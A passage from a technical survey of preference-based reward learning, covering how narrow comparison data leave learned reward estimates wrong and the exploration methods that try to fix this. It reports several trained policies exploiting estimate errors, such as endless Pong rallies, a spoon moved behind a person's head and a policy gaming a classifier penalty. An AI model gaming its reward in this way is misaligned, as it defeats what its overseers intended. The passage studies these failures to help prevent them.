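But training changes where the robot goes. The weights fitted to A, B and C put a penalty of 5/3 on time along the wall and none on time near people. If the room's layout prevents the robot from staying in the open throughout, a policy that maximises this estimate will crowd people to avoid the wall, which is how D gets its high score. The estimate of utility therefore has to be accurate in the situations that optimisation leads the robot into, and errors in the estimate help determine which situations those are.

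Zhu and colleagues show that more data of the same kind may not solve this. They construct a problem with four actions and a particular way of sampling the comparisons. If the system picks the action that scores highest under the best-fitting weights, its expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. They designed this case to be hard, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice. In the same problem, a *pessimistic* learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

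A pessimistic learner keeps every set of weights that explains the answers almost as well as the best fit, and scores each policy using the set that gives it the lowest score. Suppose the remaining weights for the cleaning robot are (1, 0, w_3), with w_3 anywhere between −10 and 10. A scores 0.8 under all of them, while D scores anything from −0.1 to 1.9, so the learner compares 0.8 with −0.1 and chooses A. Zhan and colleagues' version scores each policy by its worst-case advantage over a reference, since comparisons give information only about differences. Given enough comparisons, it does nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover, even if they cover nothing else. Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general, so practical versions have to approximate it.

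Language-model developers already do something similar. In the 2022 work on training models to follow instructions, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point while it learns from the utility estimate. Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis gives a theoretical reason for such penalties, because the penalties keep the policy within the region the data cover.

Pessimism protects the expert from D, but it doesn't help the robot learn what she wants. If her third weight had been 10, D would have been worth 1.9 to her, and the pessimistic robot would still have chosen A.

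Another reply to the objection is that the active loop can query the expert again. If D has the highest score, a system that shows its best-scoring run will show D next, and the expert will rank it below A. The loop therefore tends to correct the overestimates that optimisation encounters, provided the expert is still answering and a bad demonstration does no harm. It is much worse at correcting underestimates. Suppose the expert valued the third state highly, such as waiting to let people pass, with a true weight of 10. The run (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would be worth 2.5 to her, three times as much as A. The estimate gives it only 1/3, so a system that shows only its top-scoring runs would not show it to her.

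### What the expert believes the system can do

The cliff road example showed that the expert's answers may depend on how well she expects the system to drive, as well as on what the two runs contain. She bases that expectation partly on the runs she has watched, so a sample of only flawless driving could lead her to prefer manoeuvres that the trained car cannot carry out safely.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs with videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned people recruited online to three groups. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that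 could end badly if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error.

The researchers collected answers from 259 people. They excluded those who failed attention checks, such as one that required strongly preferring a normal drive to one that ends in a guardrail. They then removed a few more at random so that each group had 46 people. They analysed each person's average answer, counting only answers given with extremely high confidence.

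People who had seen the car crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This statistic is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. The group without an introductory video did not differ significantly from either other group.

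The study therefore supports a modest effect when people start from sharply opposed impressions. Its filters removed more than 40% of the participants and all the less confident answers, so the effect may be different among ordinary annotators. The researchers changed people's beliefs with one short video, which was enough to shift judgements about other drives. But the video was separate from the comparisons, so the results do not show whether the clips being compared have the same influence.

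The same paper reports a simulation of how an expert's mistaken beliefs affect the trained policy. A robot crossed a 7-by-7 grid, gaining 200 points at its goal, losing 200 if it fell off a cliff, and losing 1 for every other move. It moved at random a fixed share of the time, and a simulated expert ranked its runs based on how often she believed it did so. When the robot was fully reliable, a correct belief led to an average return of 7.92, and the three mistaken beliefs led to returns between 1.71 and 3.49. When half its moves were random, an expert who believed it was fully reliable trained it to walk near the cliffs, where it often fell off. Its return was −8.45, compared with −7.36 under an expert who knew the truth.

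Experts with accurate beliefs about the robot gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was a robot that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better under an expert who thought it flawless (3.11) than under one who knew its limits (1.47). Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about a system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour occasionally while they work.

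## Experiments in which the evaluator saw too little variety

The cleaning robot's utility estimate was a weighted sum, so simple algebra showed which weights a narrow sample leaves undetermined. Neural networks extrapolate less predictably, so researchers have had to run experiments, mostly with simulated experts, to find out how much a narrow sample harms their estimates.

### Collecting every comparison at the start

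Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy. The rest showed the latest runs of the policy being trained, so the expert kept seeing new behaviour. The Atari experiments began with 500 comparisons of untrained play and used 5,500 in total. With 700 answers per task, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The games were harder, and although the system learned a good deal in most of them, with human answers it never got past the first level of Qbert.

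The researchers then repeated the experiments with all the queries moved to the beginning of training. An error-free simulated expert answered them, and the results were poor. The researchers' explanation is that a policy visits different states as it improves, so a reward estimate fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a player wins a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when it passes the player's own. Some of the policies trained on early clips learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so the early clips contained much more information about missing than about winning.

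The paper shows these results only as learning curves, averaged over five runs per robot task and three per game. In the games, the early-query version also had 5,000 answers instead of 5,500, but this small difference is unlikely to explain the strange rallies. A more serious limitation is that moving the queries earlier both reduced the variety of behaviour the expert saw and took away her chance to correct the policy when it began to exploit an error. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons of beginners' play are not enough, but a more varied set of early clips might have been enough.

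### Human demonstrations as a source of variety

Random exploration may reach too few kinds of states to give the expert varied clips to compare. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one of two main weaknesses of learning from comparisons. The other is that comparisons convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour.

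To remedy this, they first trained the system to imitate human demonstrations and only then had it request comparisons of its own clips, so even the first clips could contain competent play. They tested this on nine Atari games, including three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) chosen because random exploration makes little progress in them. In most experiments, a simulated expert ranked the clips by game score, answering up to 6,800 queries per game.

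Without human demonstrations, the system made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and additional answers did not help in Hero. With demonstrations, it did much better in all three games and in Qbert, where 1,100 answers plus demonstrations beat 6,800 answers alone. A fifth of the recorded play, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations made no clear difference in most of the other games and worsened performance in Enduro, where the human player was relatively weak.

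Some of these gains came from training the policy directly on the recorded play rather than from better comparisons. Another test comes closer to isolating the effect on the utility estimate. The researchers paired the system's early clips with clips of human play and automatically recorded the human clip as the better one. Performance rose again in the three exploration games, which suggests that the estimate had lacked examples of good play. But the pairing also added about 1,000 comparisons to the largest data set, so part of the gain may come from having more data. In Breakout, the pairing made the results worse. The human players had not used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, so the automatic labels favoured mediocre play.

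### Training a new policy on a finished estimate

Ibarz and colleagues also checked whether a utility estimate remains useful after the expert stops answering. For each game they took the estimate from the most successful run with 6,800 simulated answers, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though starting with a finished estimate ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the new policy had found behaviour for which the estimate was too high.

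The clips behind these frozen estimates came from the whole of training and so covered more than beginners' play, but they showed only what one policy happened to do as it learned to succeed. A new policy can behave differently. During the original training, the expert could mark down an exploit as soon as it appeared often enough in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they froze the estimate.

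In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of failure in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run forward as fast as possible. They call the policy that trains alongside the utility estimate the *sampler*, and a new policy trained on the finished estimate a *relearner*. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of queries, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. A simulated expert answered the queries, making errors according to the Bradley–Terry model. For each setting, they trained ten estimates and five relearners on each estimate.

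Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. In an example data set from the longest training, most clips showed fast running, whereas one from a total of 1 million steps covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward estimate had overfitted to good runs and gave poor guidance to a policy that couldn't run yet. So a sample can be too narrow because it contains mostly good behaviour. The expert had seen too little of the transition from failure to success here, whereas in Pong she had seen too little winning.

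This is stronger evidence about variety than the Pong result, because the number of answers stayed constant. It is still indirect, since the researchers changed the training time, not the mix of clips. In their small grid worlds, longer training did not significantly increase the failures.

One of those grid worlds has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the system earns reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler usually stays there, so the comparisons contain little about the outer room, and a neural network may give some squares there a spuriously high score. When the estimate came from a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the estimate was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging added no information about the outer room, but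 it made a spuriously high score there less likely to exceed the inner room's scores.

Someone who wants one policy for one environment need not worry if the relearner fails, because she can keep the sampler and discard the reward estimate. But McKinney and colleagues point out that a developer who has paid people to teach a reward may later want to reuse it with a different kind of policy or a more powerful algorithm.

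### Accurate predictions and failed policies

The held-out comparisons in the crowding example could not reveal the fault because they had the same gap as the rest of the data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found similar failures in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

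They generated runs by taking a policy trained on the true reward and replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 runs from excellent to useless. A simulated expert ranked every possible pair, which made 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the resulting utility estimate and another on the true reward, with these results averaged over three training runs:

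| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the utility estimate | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the estimated reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the policies did not fail because reinforcement learning had maximised the estimate poorly. In the feeding task, the bad policy had an estimated reward of 277 and a true reward of −27, while the good policy had an estimated reward of 124 and a true reward of 129.

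In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front. As long as the spoon is in front of the face, moving it towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the direction of movement instead of closeness, and its policy moved the spoon towards the mouth and then behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement had been slightly more common in high-reward states, so the estimated reward included a small bonus for speed, and the policy collected a large reward by spinning the arm far faster than in the runs the expert ranked.

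*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors *reward confusion*. It mentions a related case from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so a system can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

Showing the expert the spoon going behind the head does not guarantee that the system will unlearn this behaviour. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the latest policy, had the simulated expert compare them with each other and with the original runs, and then updated the estimate and the policy. They repeated this process 50 times, but the policies remained poor. This result conflicts with the success of continued feedback in Atari, possibly because Tien and colleagues started from an estimate and a policy that already favoured the wrong behaviour, and adjusted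 both only slightly in each round.

They also tried to keep the policy close to the ranked runs. They trained a classifier to distinguish those runs from the policy's own and reduced the reward by a penalty based on the classifier's output. None of the four penalty strengths helped. Performance got worse because the policy also learned to exploit the classifier's errors. The theoretical case for such penalties therefore depends on a penalty that stays reliable when a policy is optimised against it.

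### Recorded data and simulated runs

Sometimes a system can't try out new behaviour, for example because a mistake could injure a patient. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) presents a method for this case called OPRL. It selects pairs of short segments from a fixed set of recorded runs for the expert to compare, then trains a policy without further contact with the environment.

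A fixed candidate pool can still be varied. In one experiment, the recordings showed a robot moving between random points in an open maze, and one of the researchers ranked segments by how well they fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. No recording contained a complete orbit, but the trained policy circled the maze continuously by joining pieces of different runs. Six other people later taught the robot the same behaviour. In another experiment, the recordings came from random attempts to control a pole hinged to a cart. The pole was upright for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the recordings and 111 under the trained policy.

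Short segments are important for this. In the earlier example of the hall and the kitchen, the expert could not express a wish for speed in one and care in the other by ranking whole runs. If she could compare segments from the hall alone, and then from the kitchen alone, she could express both wishes.

Shin and colleagues also found that a policy trained on narrow recordings can score well even when the utility estimate is bad. They took standard data sets for offline learning and replaced every reward with the same constant. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the trained policy scored 1,193 with the constant and 1,152 with the true reward. Offline methods keep a policy close to the recorded actions, so when those actions are good, the policy does well whatever the reward. In a maze with recordings of movement between random points, the score fell from 135 with the true reward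 to 31 with the constant. Testing whether a method has learned what the expert wants therefore requires varied recordings like these.

The size of the query pool may matter too. In the study with six people, each answered 100 randomly chosen queries about a maze. The researchers trained policies on 15 of those answers, selected either at random or by how much several networks disagreed about them. Random selection scored slightly higher on average (119.8 against 117.3), and when the researchers pooled all 600 answers, the two methods tied at about 122.5. With simulated answers and far larger pools, selection by disagreement had done better than random selection on four of five tasks. Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing queries helps only when there are enough to choose from. The study is small and the differences are slight, so it supports this explanation only weakly.

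Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. Their method, Sim-OPRL, simulates new runs with this model and asks the expert to compare them. These runs could include a complete orbit even if no robot had ever made one.

They also analyse the older approach of drawing queries from the recordings. If we leave out logarithmic factors, their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one has the form

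$$\text{loss} \le a\,\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + b\,\frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

Here N_o is the number of recorded steps, N_p is the number of answers, and a and b don't depend on coverage. C_T is large when the recordings poorly cover the states and actions of the best policy, which makes it hard to predict what that policy would do. C_R is the corresponding measure for learning the utility. More answers from the expert shrink only the second term, so no number of them can make up for recordings that leave out the best policy's states and actions.

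Simulated runs can reduce the number of answers needed, because the system can ask about behaviour close to what the best policy might do. But the model of the environment is learned from the same recordings, so where the recordings have gaps, the system may show the expert runs that could never happen. Sim-OPRL therefore treats uncertainty optimistically when choosing queries, so that it selects runs that might be excellent, and pessimistically when choosing the final policy. Pace and colleagues report that it outperformed querying from recordings in a range of environments.

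A person can also fill gaps in the sample by writing down part of what she wants. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a reward function written by a person and uses her rankings to learn a correction:

$$r(s, a, s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The correction g starts at zero. When the written reward contradicts the person's rankings, training favours corrections to steps that the written reward scored too highly. If the correction is simpler than the whole reward, fewer comparisons should be enough to learn it.

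Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot adds a penalty for crowding people. The robot would then no longer be indifferent to crowding after she compares A, B and C, because nothing in her answers contradicts the penalty. The method seems less suited to fixing missing rewards. If she forgot to reward the robot for waiting to let people pass, a correction aimed at excessive rewards would be slow to add that reward.

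### Telling narrowness from other causes

The HalfCheetah experiment is the clearest case of damage from a narrow sample, because the number of answers and how the simulated expert made errors were the same throughout. The endless rallies in Pong and the spoon behind the head also fit this explanation, since in both cases the policy exploited a difference that rarely appeared in the ranked runs. But Tien and colleagues did not add runs with the spoon behind the head and retrain from scratch, so they did not test the explanation directly.

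Label errors can do similar damage even when the runs stay the same. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated expert answer with Bradley–Terry errors, it mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons. The policies became much worse, although the reward estimates still predicted unseen comparisons well. In the feeding task, the errors reduced the estimate's distance from the true reward from 0.165 to 0.136 on the ranked runs, but increased it from 0.130 to 0.164 on the runs that policies produced during training. The label errors therefore did their damage outside the sample, as a narrow sample does, and a developer who sees only the failed policy may not be able to tell which caused the failure.

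A shortage of labels explains part of the failure in feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. It explains much less of the failure in the other two tasks, since success rose only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Even the gain in feeding is hard to attribute to the added comparisons alone, because the number of runs also grew, from 40 in the smallest data set to 324 in the largest.

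Other failures come from the utility estimate and its inputs. In one version of the feeding task, the learned policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the researchers hid the food's location. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. More varied runs could not have fixed this, because the estimate had no input that distinguished a full spoon from an empty one. In the reaching task, the estimate had too many inputs. Removing the joint angles and speeds, which did not affect the true reward, greatly improved the policy. A larger network did not reliably help.

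The scratching task failed even with more comparisons, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs, no label errors and no hidden information. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network's existing inputs for positions and forces were enough to determine this, but it had not learned to combine them.

Human annotators also introduce errors. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotator penalised the character's death, which the game score does not. The game was also very sensitive to mistaken labels. Annotators tended to prefer clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These answers created spots where the system could collect reward by repeating the same fruitless movements, rather than encouraging it to explore.

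## Generating varied candidates to show

A selection criterion can choose only among the runs in the candidate pool, so the system must first produce runs that differ in ways the expert might care about. Those ways are unknown, so the system needs a proxy for them, such as the states a run visits or the points on which several utility estimates differ.

### A bonus for new behaviour

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues scored each new policy by adding a diversity bonus to its estimated utility:

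$$F(u) = U(u) + \alpha\,E(u), \qquad E(u) = \min_{v \,\in\, \text{archive}} \Delta(u, v)$$

Here u describes the new policy's run, the archive holds every policy the expert has watched, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The distance Δ compares the sensorimotor states that two policies visit:

$$\Delta(u, v) = \frac{a + b - c}{\sqrt{a + c}\,\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Here a is the number of these states that only u visits, b is the number that only v visits, and c is the number that both visit. Two policies that visit the same states have a = b = 0, so their distance is −c/c = −1. Two policies that visit the same number of states but share none have a distance of 2. If each policy visits ten states that the other doesn't, and they share five, the distance is (10 + 10 − 5)/15 = 1. Since E(u) is the distance to the nearest archived policy, a policy scores low on novelty if it resembles even one earlier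 demonstration.

In the run (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the cleaning robot spends a fifth of its time waiting for people to pass. The estimate fitted to A, B and C gives this run 1/3 and gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) 4/3, so without a bonus the system would show the second run. The second run visits the same two states as A, so its E is −1. The waiting run adds a third state, so its E is (1 + 0 − 2)/√6, or about −0.41. If α is above about 1.7, the waiting run gets the higher total and the expert may see it.

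The distance depends on which states a run visits, not on how long it stays in them. A, B and C are all at a distance of −1 from each other, although the expert clearly ranks them differently.

The system multiplies α by a constant above 1 when a new demonstration is an improvement and otherwise divides it by the p-th root of that constant, so p failures cancel one success. With a constant of 2 and p = 4, a success doubles α and a failure reduces it by about 16%. The rule comes from evolutionary search, where an algorithm searches more widely when it succeeds more often than expected. One drawback is that repeated failures lower α, which makes the system rely more on its utility estimate even when errors in the estimate are causing the failures.

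The RiverSwim problem shows why the bonus is useful. A robot starts at the left end of a row of N states and should reach the right end, and the expert prefers whichever run gets further. The utility estimate gives no weight to states beyond the furthest one seen, so a run that goes one step further scores the same as the current best. The bonus breaks the tie because the new policy has a higher E than the archived policies, whose E is −1. Akrour and colleagues prove that a random variation of the best policy goes exactly one step further with probability at least 1/(eN), where e is about 2.72. With ten states, that probability is at least 1 in 28. They also prove that the system then shows this policy to the expert if α is small enough. If α is too large, the system may choose a worse run just because it is different.

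The system chooses the first two demonstrations by a separate rule, because it has no rankings yet and randomly generated policies are usually too dull to rank. The first is the policy whose run has the highest entropy, −Σ u_k ln u_k, where u_k is the fraction of time the robot spends in state k. Entropy is high when the robot divides its time evenly among many states. For example, a run of (0.8, 0.2, 0) has an entropy of 0.50, while an even split over three states has 1.10. The second demonstration is the policy furthest from the first. This rule needs varied surroundings, because in an empty arena the robot's sensors can register only one state.

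### Variety alone

Akrour and colleagues compared their method with *novelty search*, which ignores the expert's rankings and always shows the policy that differs most from its nearest neighbours in the archive. A simulated expert again ranked the runs.

Novelty search did best in a 4-by-4 grid, where the robot had to reach the opposite corner and stay there. It found an optimal policy by about the 20th demonstration, while the full method needed about 30. The grid allows 4¹⁶ policies, but they produce only 6,334 distinguishable behaviours, so a search for anything new soon finds the right one. Novelty search then moves on to other behaviour, so it found only two optimal policies on average in the first 100 demonstrations, while the full method found about 25.

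In the maze and the two-robot task, the version without a utility estimate needed several times as many demonstrations as the full method. Novelty search did even worse, though only slightly in the two-robot task. These tasks allow far more distinct behaviors than the grid does, and most of them bring the robot no closer to its goal, so the expert spends her time ranking behaviors that are new but unsuccessful.

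These results support using the utility estimate more clearly than they support the diversity bonus. The bonus helped considerably in the grid, but the paper doesn't directly compare the full method with and without it on the larger tasks. The entropy-based start made little difference after the first few demonstrations and may have reduced performance towards the end of the two-robot task.

The method also uses a lot of robot time, which matters because it was designed to work on real robots without a simulator. The system can't describe a policy's behaviour until the robot has run it, so the 39 demonstrations in the maze, each chosen from about seventy variants, took roughly 2,700 runs of 2,000 steps.

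### Exploring before the first query

*PEBBLE* (2021) also tries to avoid showing the expert an untrained policy, which covers few states and does nothing coherent. It first trains a policy to explore without expert feedback, rather than choosing among random policies, and only then starts the queries.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built on this method. In their version the exploring policy maximises the entropy of the states it visits,

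$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$$

where p(s) is how often the policy visits state s. One practical way to estimate the entropy is to measure how far each state lies from its k-th nearest neighbour among the other visited states. A policy that keeps returning to the same place gets a low score, while one that spreads out gets a high score. They used 9,000 steps of this training before the first query.

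This phase uses none of the expert's time, and *PEBBLE* can reuse the experience from it. Whenever the utility estimate changes, it relabels all its stored steps with the new estimated rewards, so the policy can still learn from steps it took while exploring.

The entropy objective rewards all new states equally. A robot arm could satisfy it by folding into many different postures without touching the door it is supposed to open. Once the queries start, the policy follows the utility estimate, and its runs may become similar again.

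### Rewarding uncertainty during training

Liang and colleagues' method, RUNE, continues exploring after the queries begin. It trains three neural networks on the expert's answers, each from different random starting weights, and rewards the policy at each step with

$$r_{\text{total}}(s, a) = \text{mean}(s, a) + \beta_t\,\text{sd}(s, a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1 - \rho)^t$$

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the three networks' predictions. Where the networks disagree, the expert has probably given little information, so the bonus steers the policy there to collect runs for new queries. The bonus fades over time, halving about every 6,900 steps with ρ = 0.0001, one of the values tested.

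Each prediction lies between −1 and 1, and β_0 is 0.05, so the bonus is small, at most 0.06 per step. It therefore affects behaviour mainly where the estimated rewards are nearly equal.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with an error-free simulated expert. They compared methods with and without RUNE in 14 combinations of task and query budget. Final success was higher with RUNE in 12 of them, and both versions reached 100% in the other two. Many of the differences could be due to chance. For closing a door with 500 queries, average success over five runs was 80% without RUNE and 100% with it. The reported spread is consistent with just one run without RUNE failing completely. They also chose the best of three decay rates for RUNE.

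Uncertainty about the reward does not guarantee relevance to the task. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, plotted where a robot arm went while learning to lock a door. After 200,000 steps with RUNE, it showed no clear preference for the area around the lock. Their own bonus grows with the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{compared}}(p)}{f_{\text{explored}}(p)}$$

where p is the position of the robot's gripper. The numerator estimates how common the position is in a sample of the expert's preference data, and the denominator how common it is in the robot's own recent experience. The aim is to send the robot back to places that people favour but it rarely visits. Their plots show it concentrating on the lock by 200,000 steps.

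SENIOR also filters the clips it uses in queries. A clip in which the arm barely moves may have a highly uncertain reward, but comparing it with another clip reveals little about the task and may produce a wrong label. The system draws random pairs, keeps the 30% with the most movement, and picks those whose two clips differ most in their main direction of movement.

Ni and colleagues added RUNE and SENIOR to *PEBBLE* and to Meta-Reward-Net, which also adjusts the utility estimate based on how well the policy's learned values predict the expert's preferences. The table shows average success on six Meta-World tasks after one million steps, with five runs per task.

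| Addition | With *PEBBLE* | With Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 54% |
| RUNE | 60% | 70% |
| SENIOR | 86% | 97% |

Both parts of SENIOR helped when the researchers tested them separately, and the combination worked best. But the simulated expert made no errors in these tests, so making clips easier to compare could not improve its answers. The improvement must come from clips that are more informative for other reasons, and the benefit to a human expert remains untested. The researchers also trained policies in simulation and then tested them on a real robot arm. SENIOR's policy opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 30% to 55% for the others, but nobody gave preferences on the real robot.

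SENIOR's bonus can also make a gap in the sample harder to fill. A position far from everything the expert has compared gets little bonus, even if the robot rarely goes there. If no comparison has involved driving close to people, the bonus does little to steer the cleaning robot towards doing so. RUNE could still lead the robot to try it if RUNE's networks predict different rewards for it.

### Drawing both policies from the posterior

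Posterior sampling explores without adding a bonus to the reward. The system in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) keeps one posterior over the reward for each state and action, and another over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, it samples a reward function and an environment model from these posteriors, computes the best policy for them, and runs it. It repeats this with a second, independent sample, and the expert compares the two runs.

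However many times the expert compares A, B and C, the posterior for the cleaning robot's third weight may stay as wide as it was at the start. If that posterior is symmetric around zero, two draws from it will have opposite signs half the time. When they do, and the weights are large enough, one of the resulting policies will seek people out and the other will avoid them. The expert then gets a comparison like A against D, which the narrow sample lacked.

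In the version that Novoseller and colleagues analyse, each guess w̃ comes from a normal distribution:

$$\tilde{w} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat{w},\; b_n^2 M_n^{-1}\right), \qquad M_n = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

Here ŵ is the best fit so far, x_i is the difference between the two runs in comparison i, b_n is a slowly growing scale factor, and λ is a constant of at least 1. M_n is the matrix Σ from the coverage coefficient, apart from λ and a division by n. The guesses therefore vary most in the directions in which the compared runs have differed least. For example, if λ = 1 and the runs in each of 99 comparisons differed by 1 in the same direction, the standard deviation of the guesses in that direction is a tenth of what it is in a direction where no runs have differed.

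This prevents the system from neglecting anything forever. If it visited some action only finitely often, the posterior for that action's reward would stay wide, and the system would eventually draw a value high enough to make trying the action worthwhile. Novoseller and colleagues prove that with high probability both policies converge to the optimal one. They measure regret as the total amount by which both runs fall short of the optimal policy's expected return. Over T steps, with S states and A actions, its asymptotic rate is

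$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

The average regret per step therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, runs of fixed length, and a utility that is a sum over steps. It also assumes that the probability of preferring one run rises linearly with its advantage in utility, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model.

The guarantee is of little use for the first few dozen queries. Under the linear model, two runs can differ by at most 1/2 in utility, because a larger difference would put the preference probability outside the range from 0 to 1. One comparison can therefore add at most 1 to the regret. With six states, two actions and runs of ten steps, the guarantee improves on this worst case only after about 2,000 comparisons.

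Its experimental results were more encouraging. In 100 runs on each of three small simulated problems, the method clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based one and came close to matching an algorithm that received the actual rewards. In a version of RiverSwim with a small, easily found reward at the wrong end, most variants of the method did best when the simulated expert made some errors. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly error-free answers made it harder for the method to abandon the small reward.

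Working out the best policy for every guess is practical only in problems with a few hundred states at most, because the computation grows quickly with the number of states. The system also tests its guesses by acting on them. A robot that randomly draws a large positive weight for crowding people will crowd them, even if nothing in the expert's answers suggests that she likes it.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, adapt the method for developers who already have a set of recorded comparisons and care only about the final policy. The old comparisons give the system a better starting posterior. It also takes into account how consistent the person who made them was and how well she knew the true reward. For a fixed set of old comparisons, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound on the final policy's shortfall is proportional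 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}$$

where H is the length of a run and K is the number of new comparisons. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The analysis again assumes finite states and actions, and also that every state is reachable.

The bound shrinks exponentially as the set of old comparisons grows, but it has no separate term for coverage. A developer shouldn't expect the same improvement from a large set that is as narrow as the comparisons of A, B and C.

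The posterior usually can't be computed exactly, so the practical version approximates each draw from it by refitting the model to a random subset of the answers, with random changes to the prior. It includes each new answer with 75% probability and each old one with 60%. Every query requires two such fits. In simulations, the method did better when the old comparisons came from a more competent rater, but the system needs an estimate of that competence to weight them properly.

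### Training several policies together

With neural networks, a common shortcut is to treat several networks trained on the same answers as draws from the posterior. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) report in *PB²* that this produces little variety. In a task where the system had to move to the top right corner of a square, the networks learned very similar rewards, and the policies trained on them took overlapping paths. In their experiments, this approach behaved much like training a single policy on a single utility estimate. The finding also weakens the case for bonuses like RUNE's, since networks can agree about behaviour the expert has never ranked.

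PB² instead trains a group of policies on one shared utility estimate and gives them an explicit reason to differ. One policy, the *anchor*, maximises only the estimated reward. Each of the others maximises

$$r(s, a) + \eta \log q(i \mid s)$$

where η sets the size of the bonus and q(i | s) is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to policy i after seeing state s. With four policies, a state that they all visit equally often adds log(1/4), or about −1.39, before multiplication by η. A state that only one of them visits adds close to 0. Each policy therefore has an incentive to find its own region.

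A policy gets this bonus only while its estimated return stays above a set fraction of the anchor's. If the fraction is 90% and the anchor has an estimated return of 100, a policy that falls to 85 goes back to maximising the estimated reward alone. This prevents some of the pointless novelty that hurt novelty search in the maze. But the threshold uses the same utility estimate that the queries are meant to correct, so it can also exclude behaviour that the expert would like but the estimate undervalues.

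Comparing runs from different policies also makes the expert's job easier. Driss and colleagues had a simulated expert give inconsistent answers when two runs had similar returns. They report that earlier methods got much worse with this expert, while PB² was considerably more robust. They have not yet tested PB² with people. It also requires training several policies and a classifier instead of one policy.

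In *PASTEL*, the population consists of small decision trees that a person can read. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each tree by four features: its reward on the task, its depth, its number of leaves, and whether it uses a particular input or action. The expert compares whole policies, and the system keeps several estimates of how she weighs the features. For each estimate, an evolutionary algorithm selects high-scoring trees, swaps branches between them, and makes random changes. The new trees join the candidate pool for the next query.

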